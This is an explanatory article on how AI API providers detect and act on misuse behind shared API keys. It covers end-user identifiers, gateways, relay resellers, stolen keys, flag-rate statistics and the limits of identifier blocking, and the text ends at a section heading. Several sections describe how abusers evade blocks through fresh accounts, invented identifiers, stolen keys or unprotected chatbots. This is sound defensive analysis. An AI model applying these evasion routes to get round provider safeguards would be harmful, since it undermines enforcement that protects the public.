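# Acting on misuse behind a shared AI API key without harming its innocent users

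## How many users come to share one API key

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, called *providers* here, run large AI models and sell access to them. Some people use these models on the provider's own website, while others use them through someone else's product, such as a writing assistant or a customer-service chatbot. The product's maker buys access to the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets the product's software send requests to the model. The provider gives the maker an *API key*, a secret string sent with each request to identify which customer to bill and hold responsible. Often the product uses the same key for all its users' requests.

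This works well until one of those people uses the model for something harmful. The provider can trace the misuse to the key, but everyone else who uses the product shares that key, and the provider may have no way to tell them apart.

The AI provider can respond to misuse in four broad ways. It can block the one user, if the requests carry a code that distinguishes that user from the others. It can slow, hold or restrict traffic, for one user or for the whole key. It can require the company that holds the key to find and stop the abuser itself. Or it can cut off the key, either by suspending it, which can be undone, or by revoking it permanently, though the company may get a new one.

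The responses differ in their *unit of enforcement*, which is what the action applies to: a single request, a user, a key, a project (a group of keys within a customer's account) or the customer's whole organisation. Larger units tend to cause more *collateral harm* (loss to users who did nothing wrong), while smaller ones may leave more *residual misuse* (misuse that continues after the action, for example because the abuser returns under a new account). The responses also differ in *leverage*, the provider's power to change the key holder's behaviour by taking or threatening an action.

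Suppose a writing app has 20,000 users, who together send 1,000,000 requests a month to a model through one API key. One user repeatedly seeks help with causing serious harm. If that user sends the average 50 requests a month, they account for 0.005% of the traffic. Cutting off the key would stop them, but it would also take the model away from the other 19,999 users, most of whom use it for ordinary tasks such as editing cover letters.

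### The path of a request

Suppose a user of the writing app selects a paragraph and asks for a shorter version. The phone sends the text to the app company's server, which checks the user's login, adds the company's instructions for the model, attaches the API key and forwards the request to the provider. The provider's system checks the key, charges the usage to the key's account, runs the model and returns the answer to the server, which passes it to the phone. The app's company is the *intermediary*, the provider's customer that holds the key and passes on requests from its users. The person with the phone is the *end user*, who reaches the model through the intermediary and has no contract with the provider.

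Intermediaries send requests through their own servers for security. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns developers never to put a key in a web page or mobile app, where a malicious user could extract it and run up the company's bill. Every request therefore reaches the provider from the intermediary's machines. OpenAI also lets customers restrict access to a list of approved network addresses, so that a stolen key is useless anywhere else. This restriction is sensible, but it guarantees that all of a customer's users arrive from the same few addresses, so the provider cannot use the address to tell them apart.

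A *shared key* is one API key that carries the requests of many end users. OpenAI's guidance tells customers not to share keys, but that rule is about colleagues passing a key around; OpenAI wants each team member to have their own. An app's end users never see the key. The app uses it to send their requests, which is a normal use of the product. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement permits customers to build the API into their own applications and offer those to end users, but forbids them to buy, sell or transfer keys.

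### What the provider sees

The provider can see when each request arrived, which account's key it used, and its content, which includes the intermediary's instructions as well as the user's text. The provider may also receive an *end-user identifier*, a stable code that the intermediary attaches to show which end user a request came from. The code is usually a hash, a scrambled string computed from something like a username. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require these identifiers for products in which individuals interact with a model, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also makes them optional. Both companies ask for hashed values, so even an intermediary that follows their guidance sends a code instead of a name.

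The provider therefore does not see who the person is or how many people share the key. A million requests a month without identifiers could come from 20,000 writers, 300 very busy ones, or a single program running in a loop. The provider also cannot easily tell whether one person asked "repeatedly", as in the example above, because two alarming requests sent forty minutes apart under the same key might come from one person persisting or from two people asking once each.

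Identifiers help with this, but the number of identifiers may not match the number of people. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a service that forwards developers' requests to several model providers. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* tells developers to send a session ID for visitors who have not signed in, so one person who visits on five days could easily produce five identifiers. The count can also be too low, as when a family or an office shares one login.

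Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a beta feature of 2026, lets a platform register each customer and attach that customer's profile to the requests it makes for them. According to Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, the platform can supply a name, a country, the account's status, the date it was opened and a hash of the email address. All of these are optional, and Anthropic does not verify the details about the customer, so it learns only what the platform chooses to report.

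The intermediary usually knows much more than the provider, because it has login records, the network address of the phone, and perhaps payment details. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires its customers to make users log in. OpenAI advises that users should generally have to register, and Anthropic only suggests that customers consider it. The operator of an app that doesn't require an account may know little more about an abuser than the provider does.

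### Kinds of pool

The writing app is the simplest example of many users sharing one key. Its users are members of the public whom the company doesn't know, and they may be able to open accounts for free.

A company's employees can also share one provider credential. In an arrangement Anthropic describes for Claude Code, its coding tool, the employer runs a *gateway*, a server between its developers and the provider. Each developer signs in to the gateway with a personal credential, and the gateway forwards everyone's requests using a single credential that belongs to the organisation. The provider sees one customer, but the employer's usage records show which developer sent each request. If the provider complains, the employer can therefore find the person responsible. The group of users is also more restricted than a consumer app's, since a dismissed employee cannot simply sign up again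 with a new email address.

Other gateways are separate businesses that serve many unrelated apps. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers a single interface to models from many providers. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, a developer can attach a code for each end user, which OpenRouter incorporates into a hashed identity and sends on when the provider requires one. Requests without a code all carry the same identity for the developer's entire account, so a block triggered by one end user can affect everyone in that account. For the writing app, that would be all 20,000 users. Developers can also use their own provider key with OpenRouter, in which case the group sharing that key should be no larger than their own user base.

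Users also come to share a key through *relay services*, unauthorised resellers that pass many buyers' requests through a pool of accounts or keys. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits them, along with services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. An ordinary intermediary has some reason to help identify an abuser, because it could lose its own access. A relay may be selling concealment. Okta, which makes login and identity software, points out in *Free tokens for sale* that a relay gives illicit customers a way to hide if it does not forward their true network addresses.

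### Pools inside pools

An intermediary's user may be an intermediary too. Suppose the writing app buys its access from a gateway rather than from the provider. The provider then sees only the gateway's key, the gateway sees the key it issued to the app, and only the app can tell one writer from another. The app's 20,000 writers are now a small part of the gateway's traffic. If the provider suspends the gateway's key, users of unrelated apps lose access too.

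Companies write their contracts with this in mind. SpaceXSI sells API access to its own models, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* allow a customer's end users to build integrations of their own for further users downstream. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement*, in its June 2026 version, licenses a customer to make the service available to the customer's own "End Customers". (A later clause forbids letting any third party use the service. Presumably that means third parties outside the licence, though the drafting does not make this clear.)

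Nesting also makes it harder to know how many people an identifier covers. Anthropic's user profiles come in two types. An "application" profile identifies an individual end user of a product, and a "passthrough" profile identifies a company to which the platform resells access. That company might be one consultant working alone or the writing app, and the profile's type doesn't show which. Blocking a passthrough profile could therefore cut off one person or all the people who use the app.

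A user's code reaches the provider only if every layer passes it along. Vercel's gateway puts the code the developer supplies in whichever field OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta uses for it, but if the app never set one, the gateway has nothing to forward. OpenRouter sends a hash instead of the developer's original code. A provider that wanted to tell the writing app which of its users had caused trouble would presumably need OpenRouter to match the hash to the original code.

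### Who answers for the users

Although many users may share a key, the contracts make one customer responsible for their activity. Under clause D.5 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer "is responsible for all activity under its account". The customer here is the intermediary, and its "Users" include both its own customers and its end users. OpenAI's clause 3.2 is more specific and makes the customer responsible for the activities of end users who reach the model through the customer's application. OpenAI (2026) kept that clause word for word in the copy of the agreement that the US General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, approved on 30 April.

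This responsibility can cost the customer money, because both agreements require it to defend the provider against outside claims arising from use that breaks the provider's rules. Both generally cap liability at one year's fees, but the cap doesn't apply to this duty. So if a victim of the abuser in the example sued the provider, the writing app's company could owe far more than it had ever paid for the model. Under its terms, Anthropic can also suspend the customer's access because of one user's breach.

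End users are not party to these agreements. SpaceXSI's terms explicitly rule out a direct contractual relationship between the company and any end user, and make the customer fully liable for what its end users do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements are each between the provider and the customer alone, which seems to have the same effect. Some of the 20,000 writers may well have a ChatGPT account too, but a separate contract covers that account.

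The provider's rules reach the app's users indirectly. The wording of Anthropic's usage policy covers the end users of products built on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. But the customer accepted the policy, and the commercial terms require both the customer and its users to comply with it. The provider therefore has no agreement with the abuser to enforce. The other 19,999 users have no contract with the provider either, so if they lose access, they have to complain to the app's operator.

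When an app reaches a model through a gateway, responsibility for misuse passes to the gateway's customer. Under OpenRouter's agreement, the customer is solely responsible for any breach of the model provider's terms. Either OpenRouter or the provider may cut off the customer's access to the model, with or without notice, and the customer must contact the provider to resolve the matter. The writing app would then have to negotiate with a provider that may know it only by a hash.

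This generally puts responsibility on the company most likely to be able to identify the abuser, which seems right. It fits less well when the app never asked its users to log in, because the company is still responsible for the abuser but may be no more able than the provider to identify them.

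## Working out who is behind the misuse

Under these contracts, the company that holds the key is responsible for misuse, whoever commits it. The provider still has to work out who did, because the right response depends on it. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was generating illicit content with its customers' keys for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft learned only by investigating that thieves had scraped the keys from public websites. Until then, the evidence would also have fitted customers who broke the rules themselves, or customers with a few users who did.

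### Four situations that look alike

The simplest possibility is that a few people are abusing a platform against its operator's wishes. The provider should then block those people or have the platform do it, which stops most of the harm without cutting off anyone else.

Some platforms tolerate abuse, perhaps because the abusers pay or because moderation costs money. Blocking users one at a time achieves little there, since the platform keeps admitting more abusers. The provider has to get the operator to change, probably by demanding action by a deadline and credibly threatening suspension. In the most extreme case, the operator is the abuser. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. If an app like that runs on an API key, its users are the victims, and cutting off the key protects them.

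The key may instead belong to a relay service, a business that exists to get around the provider's rules. A warning is unlikely to change how it operates, and the provider can't rely on any user codes it supplies. The sensible response is to close the relay's accounts, including as many linked ones as the provider can find.

The misuse may also come from a thief using an honest company's key. In that case the company's users have done nothing wrong, and blocking one of them wouldn't stop the misuse. The company needs to hear about the theft quickly and get a new key. It shouldn't face a penalty for what the thief did, though it may have been careless with the key.

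If a provider mistakes a stolen key for one whose owner tolerates misuse, it might give the owner two weeks to improve its moderation while the thief runs up the bill. If it mistakes the writing app for a relay, 19,999 people lose a product they were using properly.

### The rate of flagged requests

Suppose the provider runs a classifier, a program that flags requests that look harmful, on everything the writing app sends. It wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, but with 1,000,000 requests a month, that produces 1,000 false flags even when nobody misuses the app. If the abuser then sends 200 harmful requests on top of their usual 50 harmless ones, and the classifier catches all 200, the key's total rises from 1,000 flags to 1,200, and its flag rate from 0.10% to 0.12%.

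A provider might not notice 200 extra flags in a month. If each false flag were an independent accident, the monthly count would typically vary by only about 32 (the square root of 1,000), and the increase would stand out clearly. But a single event can cause many false flags. A new feature for thriller writers, or a poisoning in the news, could plausibly add that many. Even a provider that spotted the increase would not know its cause, because five out of six flags would be false, and the rate would be the same if 200 different people had each sent one harmful request.

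Counting flags without dividing by traffic is worse. The table compares the writing app with two other invented customers, using the same classifier.

| Customer | Requests a month | Harmful requests | False flags | Total flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing app | 1,000,200 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.12% |
| Large honest platform | 10,000,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.10% |
| Small abusive app | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 50% |

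A rule that acted on any key with more than 5,000 flags would apply to the large platform, where nobody misused anything, but not to the small app, where half the requests are harmful. It would apply to the platform every month, however carefully the operator policed its users, because the flag count would fall below the threshold only if the platform lost half its traffic.

The rate is fairer to large platforms, but on a key that carries 20 requests a month, one false flag makes it 5%. On the large platform, 2,000 harmful requests would raise the rate only to 0.12%, so much abuse could go unnoticed. Honest use also looks harmful more often in some products than in others. A tool for toxicologists or security testers might have a rate of 1% with no abusers, so the provider should compare it with similar products and not with a writing app.

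Reading some of the flagged requests helps with all of this. If a reviewer at the provider read 60 of the writing app's 1,200 flagged requests, chosen at random, about ten would be actual misuse. If the app sends identifiers, the reviewer would also see that those requests all came from the same user.

### Which users the flags belong to

If the intermediary sends user identifiers, the provider can sort the flags by user. Each month, the writing app averages one false flag for every 20 users, while the abuser has 200 flags. If false flags fell at random and everyone used the app equally, about 975 of the 20,000 users would have at least one a month, about 24 would have two or more, and in most months nobody would have three. Chance can't explain one user having 200 flags, and the remaining flags look like ordinary noise, which is the pattern to expect from a bad user on an honest platform.

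Innocent users can also collect flags for reasons other than chance. A classifier tends to repeat its mistakes, so a nurse who asks about overdoses every day, or a novelist writing about a poisoner, could collect dozens. Someone who sends 5,000 harmless requests should expect five false flags. Dividing each user's flags by their total requests corrects for heavy use, since that person's rate is 0.1% while the abuser's is 80% (200 of 250). It doesn't help the nurse, so someone still has to read the requests.

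If an identifier covers a whole office or a reseller's customers, 200 flags on it may be normal. The provider can also make the opposite error and mistake one person with many accounts for many people. If each of the 200 harmful requests came from a different account, those accounts would be hard to tell apart from the roughly 975 innocent users who were falsely flagged. The provider would see slightly more misuse across the whole platform, which could easily look like lax moderation.

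Flags spread across many users are therefore weak evidence that a platform tolerates abuse. The evidence is stronger when many users each have a high rate of real violations, because an operator that looked at all would presumably have noticed. In either case, the provider can trust the pattern only as far as it trusts whoever sends the user identifiers, since a relay can invent them and a thief can leave them out or copy their format.

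### Relay services and their customers

Relays are hard to detect by examining one key at a time, since each account may carry only a small part of the traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is a normal technique, but Anthropic forbids competitors to use Claude for it and doesn't sell access in China. According to Anthropic, the three companies made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could send.

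The companies reached Claude through commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made the campaign harder to detect. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. In its example, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless by itself but suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. Anthropic used request metadata to identify particular researchers, and other companies that had seen the same actors corroborated some of the findings.

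Anthropic has since reported early evidence, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That figure concerns only distillation, and a relay can carry many other kinds of request.

Most of a relay's buyers may have nothing to do with distillation. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that buyers include students, professors, hobbyists and technology workers, and that some relays charge as little as 10% of the official price. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House have both misread this much larger trade as something a few Chinese laboratories designed for copying models. The two accounts partly agree, since Anthropic also describes unrelated customers in the traffic. Qian adds that relay operators may sell their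 customers' logs as training data, in which case a student debugging homework could be supplying a distiller without knowing it. Nobody has verified how common such sales are.

Many of these buyers are knowingly getting around a regional restriction, so they aren't innocent in the way the writing app's users are. But Qian's list of customers includes developers who build the relay's access into their own products, and the people who use those products may not know that a relay is involved. A low price doesn't always reveal the relay, either. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examined 20 relays and found that ten advertised the official price or more. People also use relays because payment is more convenient or because the provider doesn't serve their region. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes that researchers, too, may need a model for their work and have no official way to buy it.

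The technical signs of a relay are ambiguous too, because honest gateways also put many customers behind one credential. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways with OpenAI and Anthropic and found that none gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. Relays often run the same sort of software. Matt Lenhard's investigation, summarised in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026), found that resellers mostly use two legitimate open-source programs, one-api and new-api. A provider that recognised the software would learn very little about who was running it.

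Timing has the same weakness. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, used only the times at which requests arrived and answers finished to work out which accounts shared a control program. When the search started from a few accounts already known to belong to a campaign, it often ranked the other members highly within 20 minutes. But the method also detected a legitimate company in the test that spread its work over several keys, just as it detected the campaigns. If there were ten such honest arrangements for every campaign, a provider that searched by timing alone would be wrong about ten times in eleven. Khilar recommends starting from evidence of actual misuse, using timing to find related accounts, and not punishing anyone automatically because of timing.

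Closing one account does little to stop a relay. Anthropic says that new accounts replace banned ones, and Qian thinks a relay's suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. The provider has to find the linked accounts for a ban to have much effect, but the weaker the evidence linking an account, the more likely it belongs to an innocent user.

### Stolen keys and changes in volume

A sudden jump in traffic is probably the best early sign of theft. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case, investigated by Google's threat intelligence group and its security company Mandiant, in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. The writing app sends about 11,000 requests in an average eight hours, so the same theft would multiply its traffic more than forty times.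 The stolen calls cost almost $2 each, so they were presumably long requests to expensive models, and the provider should watch spending as well as the number of requests.

The thief was supplying the stolen key to Jet Night, a relay that sold supposedly unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. The victim's ordinary users, Jet Night's harmless buyers and any abusers among them could all have been using the same key. Replacing the key separates the victim's users from Jet Night's buyers, because only the victim gets the new one. Jet Night has announced several outages, which the researchers think were probably caused by victims discovering the thefts and revoking their keys.

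People who buy access from key thieves can do serious harm under an honest company's name. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) attributes the 2024 incident to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. The group collected exposed customer credentials, altered the AI services it reached with them, and resold access with instructions for making harmful content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that a seller on a criminal forum has offered an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen keys. The provider would see the tool's attacks coming from the key of a company that had nothing to do with them.

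Volume can mislead in both directions. A legitimate app's traffic may double after a popular video or a product launch, and a programming error can make it send the same request repeatedly. Mandiant found several victims whose AI services were off until intruders turned them on, so activity on a dormant account is worth checking, but every new product also starts with no traffic. Some theft barely affects volume. One group tested keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts, and the hacking tool lets its buyer set a spending cap. Volume is also nearly useless for finding a bad user on a legitimate platform, since the abuser's 200 requests increase the writing app's traffic by 0.02%.

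The provider can combine volume with what it already sees. Someone who has only the writing app's key will probably send requests from unfamiliar network addresses, without the app's instructions to the model or its user codes. If all of these change at the same moment as the volume, theft is much more likely than a successful launch. (A move to a new server could change the addresses, but the instructions should stay much the same.)

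This check fails when the abuser sends requests through the company's chatbot and so doesn't need the key, because those requests come from the company's server with the correct instructions attached. Lenhard found resellers doing this with unprotected customer-support bots, and Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace whose suppliers searched the internet for exposed AI services, including chatbots that required no login. Replacing the key wouldn't help, because the chatbot would start using the new one, so the company has to secure the chatbot.

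Okta reports that some providers act on suspected theft before they are certain, automatically logging affected users out and removing their payment cards to limit the damage. That seems reasonable for a single person's account, but a false alarm on a shared key would do much more harm.

### The intermediary's answer to a warning

The provider can warn the intermediary, giving the times of several flagged requests and asking which users sent them. An honest platform with decent records should be able to find the user and say what it did about them. A company whose key has been stolen should find that the requests don't appear in its records, which is hard to learn any other way. A platform that tolerates abuse may ignore the warning, or promise action and change nothing.

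No provider seems to have published figures on how intermediaries respond, so it is unclear how well this works. A two-person company may miss the email for a week, and one that keeps few records to protect privacy can't match requests to users even if it wants to. A relay might reply within the hour but name a customer who doesn't exist, and any dishonest operator could claim that its key was stolen.

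The provider can learn more from what happens after the writing app replies than from the reply itself. If the app removes the abuser, its flags should fall back to about 1,000 a month. If the app says that someone stole its key, the misuse should stop once the old key is disabled. Misuse that continues under the new key suggests either that the thief still has access or that there was no thief. But an abuser who opens another account can make an honest platform look as though it did nothing, so the provider would need to see how quickly the platform removes each new account.

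Counting warnings has the same problem as counting flags. A platform with 200,000 users will receive ten times as many justified warnings as the writing app if the same proportion of its users are abusive. Three warnings in a year might be a bad record for the small app and a very good one for the large platform. How quickly and thoroughly a platform responds to each warning is a fairer measure, because it doesn't automatically get worse as the platform grows.

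The warning also has to reach the right person. Google's researchers found intruders who had created hidden accounts inside victims' systems to keep their access, including one disguised as a billing tool. Such an intruder might be able to read a notice sent to the account's dashboard, or even answer it. If the provider suspects theft, it should contact someone at the company through a separate channel, such as a phone number the company supplied before the misuse began.

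## Blocking one end user by identifier

If the evidence points to one user of an honest app, the provider can block that user without affecting the app's other users. The block works through the end-user identifier, so it depends heavily on the app, which creates the identifier and decides what happens to the person's account afterwards.

### From an account number to an error

Suppose the writing app's abuser has account number 48213. The app's server puts that number through a hash function, which always gives the same string for the same input and can't practically be reversed. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string is usually written as 64 characters and might begin with 7c1e09. A careful app also mixes its own secret into the calculation so that outsiders can't produce the same string from the account number.

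The server then includes the string in every request it sends for account 48213. OpenAI's field for it is `safety_identifier`, which replaced an older field, `user`, according to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*. When a classifier flags one of these requests, the provider can count the flag against 7c1e09 as well as against the key. After enough flags, the provider blocks requests that carry the string, still without knowing whose it is.

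If the app keeps sending the abuser's requests, OpenAI will answer each one with an "identifier blocked" error, while the other 19,999 users are unaffected. If the app's developers never planned for this error, the abuser may see only a message that something went wrong, and may keep trying. A better app recognises the error, finds the account and closes it. If it never stored the identifier, it can find the account by hashing all 20,000 account numbers again and looking for a match, which takes well under a second. Customers can also route OpenAI's warnings and deactivation notices about an identifier to their own support or investigation staff, as OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains.

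An app can't always find the account from the ID in a provider's warning, which leaves the warning of little use. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an app developer who was already filling in the `user` field complained that the ID in OpenAI's warning email matched none of the app's users and wasn't in the right format. Another participant suggested that an outsider was sending requests through the app with a made-up ID. OpenAI might also have converted the app's IDs into its own codes. The thread doesn't confirm either explanation, and one anecdote can't show how common the problem is.

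### OpenAI's two sets of rules

The most severe measure in OpenAI's general guide is a complete block on a user's identifier, which OpenAI applies when it has high confidence that the user violated its policies. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". In less certain cases, it may delay the answer while it runs more checks. The guide currently applies these measures to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, though the criteria may change. Someone who used the writing app to produce scam emails might therefore never trigger a block, even if the app sent identifiers.

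OpenAI treats individual users more leniently under its rules for hacking. Its *Cybersecurity checks* cover API models that it rates as high or critical cybersecurity risks. After human review and warnings, OpenAI may temporarily revoke one user's access, and that user's requests then fail with a `cyber_policy` error. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before "the 7-day period" ends, which suggests that a revocation normally lasts a week. If the customer has not implemented identifiers, OpenAI may revoke access for the whole organisation instead.

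It isn't clear why a suspected hacker should be blocked for a week and a suspected poisoner permanently. The reason may be that much legitimate security work resembles an attack, and OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks are still being calibrated and will occasionally flag defenders. But checks on biological content also produce false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of the monitor that decides whether biological content is too dangerous to show. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, it caught about 84% of the dangerous ones, but about 35% of the conversations it flagged were harmless. OpenAI had tuned the monitor to miss as little as possible and accepted more false alarms as a result.

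This doesn't mean that 35% of blocked users are innocent, because the test used borderline cases, a block requires high confidence, and OpenAI describes a review process that combines automated systems with people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published an error rate for blocks on individual users. Still, some errors are certain at large scale. If a provider blocked 1,000 identifiers a year and was right 98% of the time, 20 innocent people would lose access, and under the general guide none of them could have their identifier restored.

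### Developers who send no identifiers

OpenAI's user identifiers are optional. But when the company introduced the identifier field with GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that if it saw repeated requests for harmful biological information from a customer, it would recommend that the customer use the field and might revoke access if the customer declined.

The equivalent passage in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is milder. Customers with many end users "can include" an identifier, which lets OpenAI act against particular people and reduces the potential for collateral harm to harmless applications. The passage mentions no penalty for leaving the identifier out, but under the cybersecurity rules, everyone in an organisation that does so can now lose access because of one user. OpenAI seems to have moved from threatening customers who refuse to provide identifiers to telling customers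 what it will do if it can't distinguish their users.

### Anthropic's identifiers

Anthropic's field is `metadata.user_id`, which *Create a Message* defines as an optional string of up to 512 characters that Anthropic "may use" to help detect abuse. This is much vaguer than OpenAI's statement. It doesn't commit Anthropic to blocking an individual user, and it includes no equivalent of the "identifier blocked" error.

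Anthropic tells developers that identifiers let it pinpoint violations more precisely, and suggests that customers themselves warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. So with Claude, Anthropic would more likely tell the writing app which identifier the harmful requests carried, and the app would close the account. This approach depends on the app acting, but unlike with a block by the provider, the app can reverse the decision itself if it was wrong.

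The newer user profiles may give Anthropic more direct control. Anthropic can approve a profile and later withdraw the approval, which presumably lets it change what one of a platform's customers may do without affecting the others. Anthropic says a platform can also generate an enrolment link to send to the end user. If enrolling requires the person to prove something directly to Anthropic, that identity would be much harder to fake than a code the platform supplies.

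### Through a gateway

If the writing app buys its access through a gateway, the gateway may change the identifier on the way.

With OpenRouter, the app puts 7c1e09 in a field called `user`. OpenRouter replaces that string with its own hash, such as b93f52. The provider can block b93f52, and the block will hold as long as the app keeps sending 7c1e09 for the same person. But the app would be unable to match a notice about b93f52 to one of its users.

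OpenRouter also keeps an optional register of a customer's end users, in which the customer can mark someone as deactivated. OpenRouter treats the entry as an administrative record and still serves that person's requests, so the app has to refuse them itself.

Vercel passes on the app's own string in each provider's field, even when another cloud company, such as Amazon, serves the model. The app's developers would therefore recognize the identifier in a notice about 7c1e09. However, Vercel limits identifiers to 64 characters and, for requests in one common format, cuts off anything longer. A SHA-256 hash fits exactly. If the developers had added "writingapp-" at the front, Vercel would drop the last 11 characters of the hash. The shortened identifiers would still distinguish the users but would no longer exactly match the app's records.

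Requests without an identifier carry the largest risk because they all share one identity on OpenRouter. Suppose 2,000 of the writing app's users, including the abuser, have an old version that sends no identifier. Blocking the shared identity would cut off all 2,000, while the 18,000 users with the new version would be unaffected. The developers would probably start by looking for a bug in the old version.

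### How a blocked person returns

An identifier is only useful for blocking if it stays the same. If an app generated a random code for each request, the abuser's 200 harmful requests would appear to come from 200 people. More ordinary mistakes can also change the identifier. A hash of an email address changes if the user switches to a new address or capitalizes a letter, so it is safer to hash an internal account number. If the app replaces the secret used to compute the hash, every user gets a new identifier and every existing block stops working.

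A block can also miss some requests within a single app. An identifier sent with text requests doesn't automatically apply to images or live voice, so OpenAI tells developers to supply the same value separately for each. If the writing app added a voice feature and its developers forgot this step, the abuser could still make requests by voice after being blocked in text.

Visitors who haven't logged in are harder to block, because a session ID typically lasts only as long as a cookie in the browser. A blocked visitor can delete the cookie and return under a new ID with no history. Blocking therefore does little for an app that gives anonymous visitors full use of the model, although the app could still limit what anyone can do before logging in.

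A blocked user can open another account, and how much this weakens the block depends on how much time and money a new account takes. Suppose an abuser sends 200 harmful requests a month, about seven a day, and the provider takes three days to detect them, review them and block the identifier. The abuser can send about 20 harmful requests from each account before it is blocked, and so needs ten accounts a month. If opening a free account takes two minutes, replacing blocked accounts takes the abuser 20 minutes a month, and the block prevents almost nothing. If each account costs $10 and needs a different payment card, the abuser has to spend $100 a month and find ten cards, which would stop many people.

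The provider can't by itself make it harder for a blocked user to open a new account in a developer's app. OpenAI tells developers that its blocks work only if the developers prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. It suggests requiring a login linked to an existing Google or Facebook account or, for more protection, a credit card or identity document. Each of these requirements also keeps out some honest people. On a writing app, for example, students without credit cards may be much more common than people seeking help with a weapon.

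Even a block that someone can evade may help, because it interrupts them. OpenAI expects that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with specific problems over many steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". This argument is sensible for long projects but much weaker for harms that need only one good answer, or for tasks that an abuser can divide into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI's analysis of hacking risks includes people who spread a harmful project across several accounts and products.

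Someone blocked in the writing app may also move to a different app that uses the same model. The second app will have its own account numbers and probably its own secret, so the provider will receive a different code and treat the person as new. If both apps hashed the same email address with the same function and no secret, the codes would match, and the provider could in principle recognise the abuser. But blocking across customers by matching strings alone would be risky. OpenAI's sample code uses the identifier `user_123456`, and two small apps that copied this format could easily give the same code to different people.

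### Blocking the wrong person

When a family, an office or a reseller's customers share one identifier, blocking it to stop one person blocks everyone else who uses it. The provider may not be able to tell in advance that an identifier is shared, though one with 3,000 requests a day at all hours probably doesn't represent a single person.

An innocent person can also lose access because someone else used their account. A thief who buys a stolen password for the writing app sends requests under the victim's identifier, and if the provider blocks that identifier, the thief moves on to another stolen password. If the phone chooses the identifier and the app's server forwards it without checking, an abuser can attach someone else's identifier to a harmful request without needing a password. The server should therefore calculate the identifier itself from the logged-in account.

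A wrongly blocked user has little chance of correcting the mistake alone. OpenAI asks people who report repeated mistaken blocks to send its support team the exact message, the model, the time and, if available, the request ID. But someone using the writing app may have seen only a spinning wheel. They will have to complain to the app's operator, who can look up the details and send them to OpenAI.

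Suppose the blocked user is a toxicologist who was editing a paper, and the operator is satisfied that the work is legitimate. OpenAI says it can't unblock the identifier. The operator could easily create a new one by adding a character to the toxicologist's account number before hashing it, and the requests would work again. But an operator helping an abuser evade a block would do the same thing, and OpenAI would have trouble telling the two cases apart. The operator would be wise to ask OpenAI first. It would be better still if OpenAI built a way to reverse its blocks, especially since it already restores access under its cybersecurity rules.

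### Identifiers that an intermediary invents

Blocking by identifier depends on the intermediary sending truthful identifiers, and a relay service has no reason to do so. It could attach a new code to every request, so that blocking one code wouldn't stop the next request, or it could give its riskiest customers a supply of disposable codes. The provider can't check a hash against a real person, and the unverified details in Anthropic's user profiles don't necessarily help.

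A provider can detect crudely invented identifiers by counting requests. The writing app sends an average of 50 requests a month for each identifier, while a relay that used a new identifier for every request would average one. An honest app with many anonymous visitors could also have a low average, so the provider should ask about it before assuming the identifiers are invented. A more careful relay could assign identifiers so that each appeared to make about 50 requests a month, and the counts alone wouldn't expose it.

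Once there is good reason to think the identifiers are false, blocking them one at a time is pointless, and the provider has to act against the intermediary. OpenAI says it looks for signs of developers trying to get around its biological and chemical safeguards, and may respond by withholding answers, revoking access to the model or suspending the account. An intermediary that invents identifiers therefore risks action against its whole account, which real identifiers are supposed to prevent.

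### What hashing does for privacy

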